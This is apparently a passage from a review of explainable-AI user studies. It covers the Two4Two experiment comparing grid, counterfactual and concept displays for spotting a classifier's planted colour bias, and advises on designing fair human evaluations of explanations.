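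The researchers then added two biases. In the ambiguous range, where the legs don't identify the class, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a classifier could gain accuracy by using colour. Block shape also correlated with class, with mostly cubes for Peeky and mostly rounded blocks for Stretchy, but only where the legs already identified the class. The background colour and the animal's posture were random.

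They trained an invertible network on these images, and it classified 96.7% of the test images correctly. To find out what it relied on, they changed one property at a time and recorded how its answer and score changed.

| Property | Decisions reversed | Median change in score | Share of the change that a straight line explains (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
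| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

Leg position mattered most by far, followed by colour. Counting block shape as relevant but posture (bending and rotation) as irrelevant depends on the last column. Changing either one reversed nearly the same share of decisions, but shape changes tended to move the score in a consistent direction, while posture changes moved it either way. A participant could therefore reasonably call posture relevant, even though that answer is wrong by the study's definition.

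The 240 participants of the main study each saw one of three displays:

- **A plain grid.** Fifty images in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score from "very certain" of one animal to "very certain" of the other. This was the baseline, as it uses only the classifier's outputs.
- **Counterfactual images.** Each row showed one animal changing step by step as its score moved from one class to the other. If z is the image's code and w holds the weights of the network's last step, the altered code is z + αw, and a larger α gives a larger change in the score. The network then runs backwards to turn each code into an image.
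- **Discovered concepts.** The researchers factorised the activity in one of the network's layers, much as ICE does, and kept five concepts. Each came with example images in which highlighting showed where the concept appeared.

Participants watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then decided whether each of five properties was relevant to the classifier, earning £0.40 for each correct decision, and explained their answers in writing. Guessing would give 50% correct decisions on average. The researchers excluded 48 people whose written explanations were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding.

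| Display | Participants kept | Overall | Legs | Colour | Background | Shape | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | 62 | 84.5% | 100.0% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 90.3% | 71.0% |
| Plain grid | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% | 93.0% | 70.4% |
| Discovered concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% |

Overall, the counterfactual images did about as well as the grid, and the difference could easily be due to chance. They were significantly better for the legs and for colour, the two properties that mattered most. Colour was the bias that people most often missed in the grid. In a preliminary study of the grid alone, only 49% of participants answered correctly about colour.

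The counterfactual images did worse than the grid on the background because they changed it very slightly. The researchers had trained a second network to measure the properties, and it measured an average change of 0.045 for the background, against 0.662 for leg position. Twenty-one participants mentioned noticing the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. An almost invisible change can thus mislead people who assume that everything in the strip matters.

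The size of a change wasn't a reliable guide to importance either. The images changed block shape by 0.624 and colour by only 0.440, although the classifier relied more on colour. Participants only had to say whether a property was relevant, but if they had been asked to rank the properties, the strips might have led them to put shape above colour.

### Why the concepts did so badly

When shown the concepts, participants scored below chance on all five properties. People who were just confused would have scored about 50%, so the display must have misled them. More than 80% said that the background was relevant, and a majority said that the legs weren't.

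Their written answers suggest why. One participant expected the highlighting to pick out the legs and part of the spine if leg position mattered, but found that it always covered at least the whole animal. Another saw rows with the animal highlighted and couldn't tell whether the highlighting referred to its colour, shape or rotation. Many expected the highlighting to cover a relevant feature completely and consistently, but it didn't.

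These particular concepts were part of the problem. They came from a single layer, about halfway through the network, that divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid, so the highlighting was bound to be coarse. The layer's activity included negative numbers, which ruled out non-negative factorisation, a method that tends to give separate parts. The five concepts were the best of ten, but their correlations with the classifier's score were only 0.21 to 0.34, so even the strongest accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the score.

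The display also made the task harder. Sixt and colleagues didn't sort the concept images into "more Peeky" and "more Stretchy" because the correlations were weak and they feared that sorting would confuse people. Participants who saw the grid often used its columns in their reasoning, so those who saw the concepts lacked a helpful source of information. A version with several layers, stronger concepts and sorted images might have done much better.

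The limits of segments would still apply, since highlighting can't separate the blocks' colour from their shape or show where the legs are relative to the spine. These limits also help explain why concepts did well in *CRAFT*'s test, where the husky classifier relied on snow and grass, which fill separate regions that can be highlighted.

Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that fails on Two4Two is unlikely to succeed on photographs with overlapping properties. That seems right for the highlighting, but the result doesn't show that discovered concepts fail in general. The success of the counterfactual images may not carry over to photographs either, because the images vary in only a few ways and the classifier itself could generate them.

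### Designing a test

None of these studies compares segments, parts and latent factors on one classifier. Two4Two comes closest because both of its explanations are of the same network, but it didn't include segments, and its counterfactual images changed all the relevant properties together rather than one latent factor at a time. The 2026 studies measure recognition and ratings, so the main evidence on prediction and on finding biases still dates from 2021 and 2022.

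A study that filled this gap would need a baseline without explanations. Two4Two's grid is a good one, since anyone with access to a classifier can sort images by score. Without it, the 84.5% for counterfactual images would have looked like a success for the explanations, even though people could learn nearly as much from the scores alone. A misleading control, like the eye-catching regions in Colin and colleagues' study, is also worth including because it shows whether people improve just because they have more to look at. A different group of people should see each display, since anyone who sees the same images twice will learn from the first round.

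The task needs a known answer, which researchers should measure on the trained classifier, because the classifier may not use a bias planted in its training images. The choice of bias can also determine which kind of feature does best. Snow suits segments, beak shape suits parts, and an overall tint suits latent factors. A fair comparison would plant all three biases in one set of images, check that the classifier uses each, and report the results for each bias separately.

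The test should include some images that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, a participant who ignores the explanations and names the animal will predict its answer correctly 95% of the time. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as in the husky test, the same strategy scores 50%. Including wrong answers also lets researchers see whether an explanation makes people believe the classifier's mistakes. If an explanation could give away the label, as SketchXplain's drawings can, the researchers should remove the explanation before participants make their predictions.

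The number of participants matters most when the expected difference is small. If each person gives one yes-or-no answer, a study needs about 150 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% correct, at the usual 5% significance level. Two4Two had 59 to 71 people per group after exclusions, so the lack of a significant difference between the grid and the counterfactual images doesn't show that they are equally good. It excluded 9 people from the grid group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. If researchers exclude people who were confused by an explanation, the explanation will look better than it is, so they should report the results with and without exclusions.

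One weakness of the *DisParQ* survey was its small sample of features, which more participants can't make up for. Cost isn't always an obstacle to these studies. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for one 50-participant *HIVE* study, while Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one new explanation with their grid would cost about £1,400.

Finally, the participants should resemble the people who will read the explanations. SketchXplain's drawings of skin lesions are meant partly to help clinicians and patients talk to each other. Ten people tried them, and some found the plain outline quicker to read, but none had clinical training. The readers' purpose should also determine what the study measures. Merlin's users mostly wanted to get better at identifying birds, so a study for them should test whether they can identify more birds a week later without the app.
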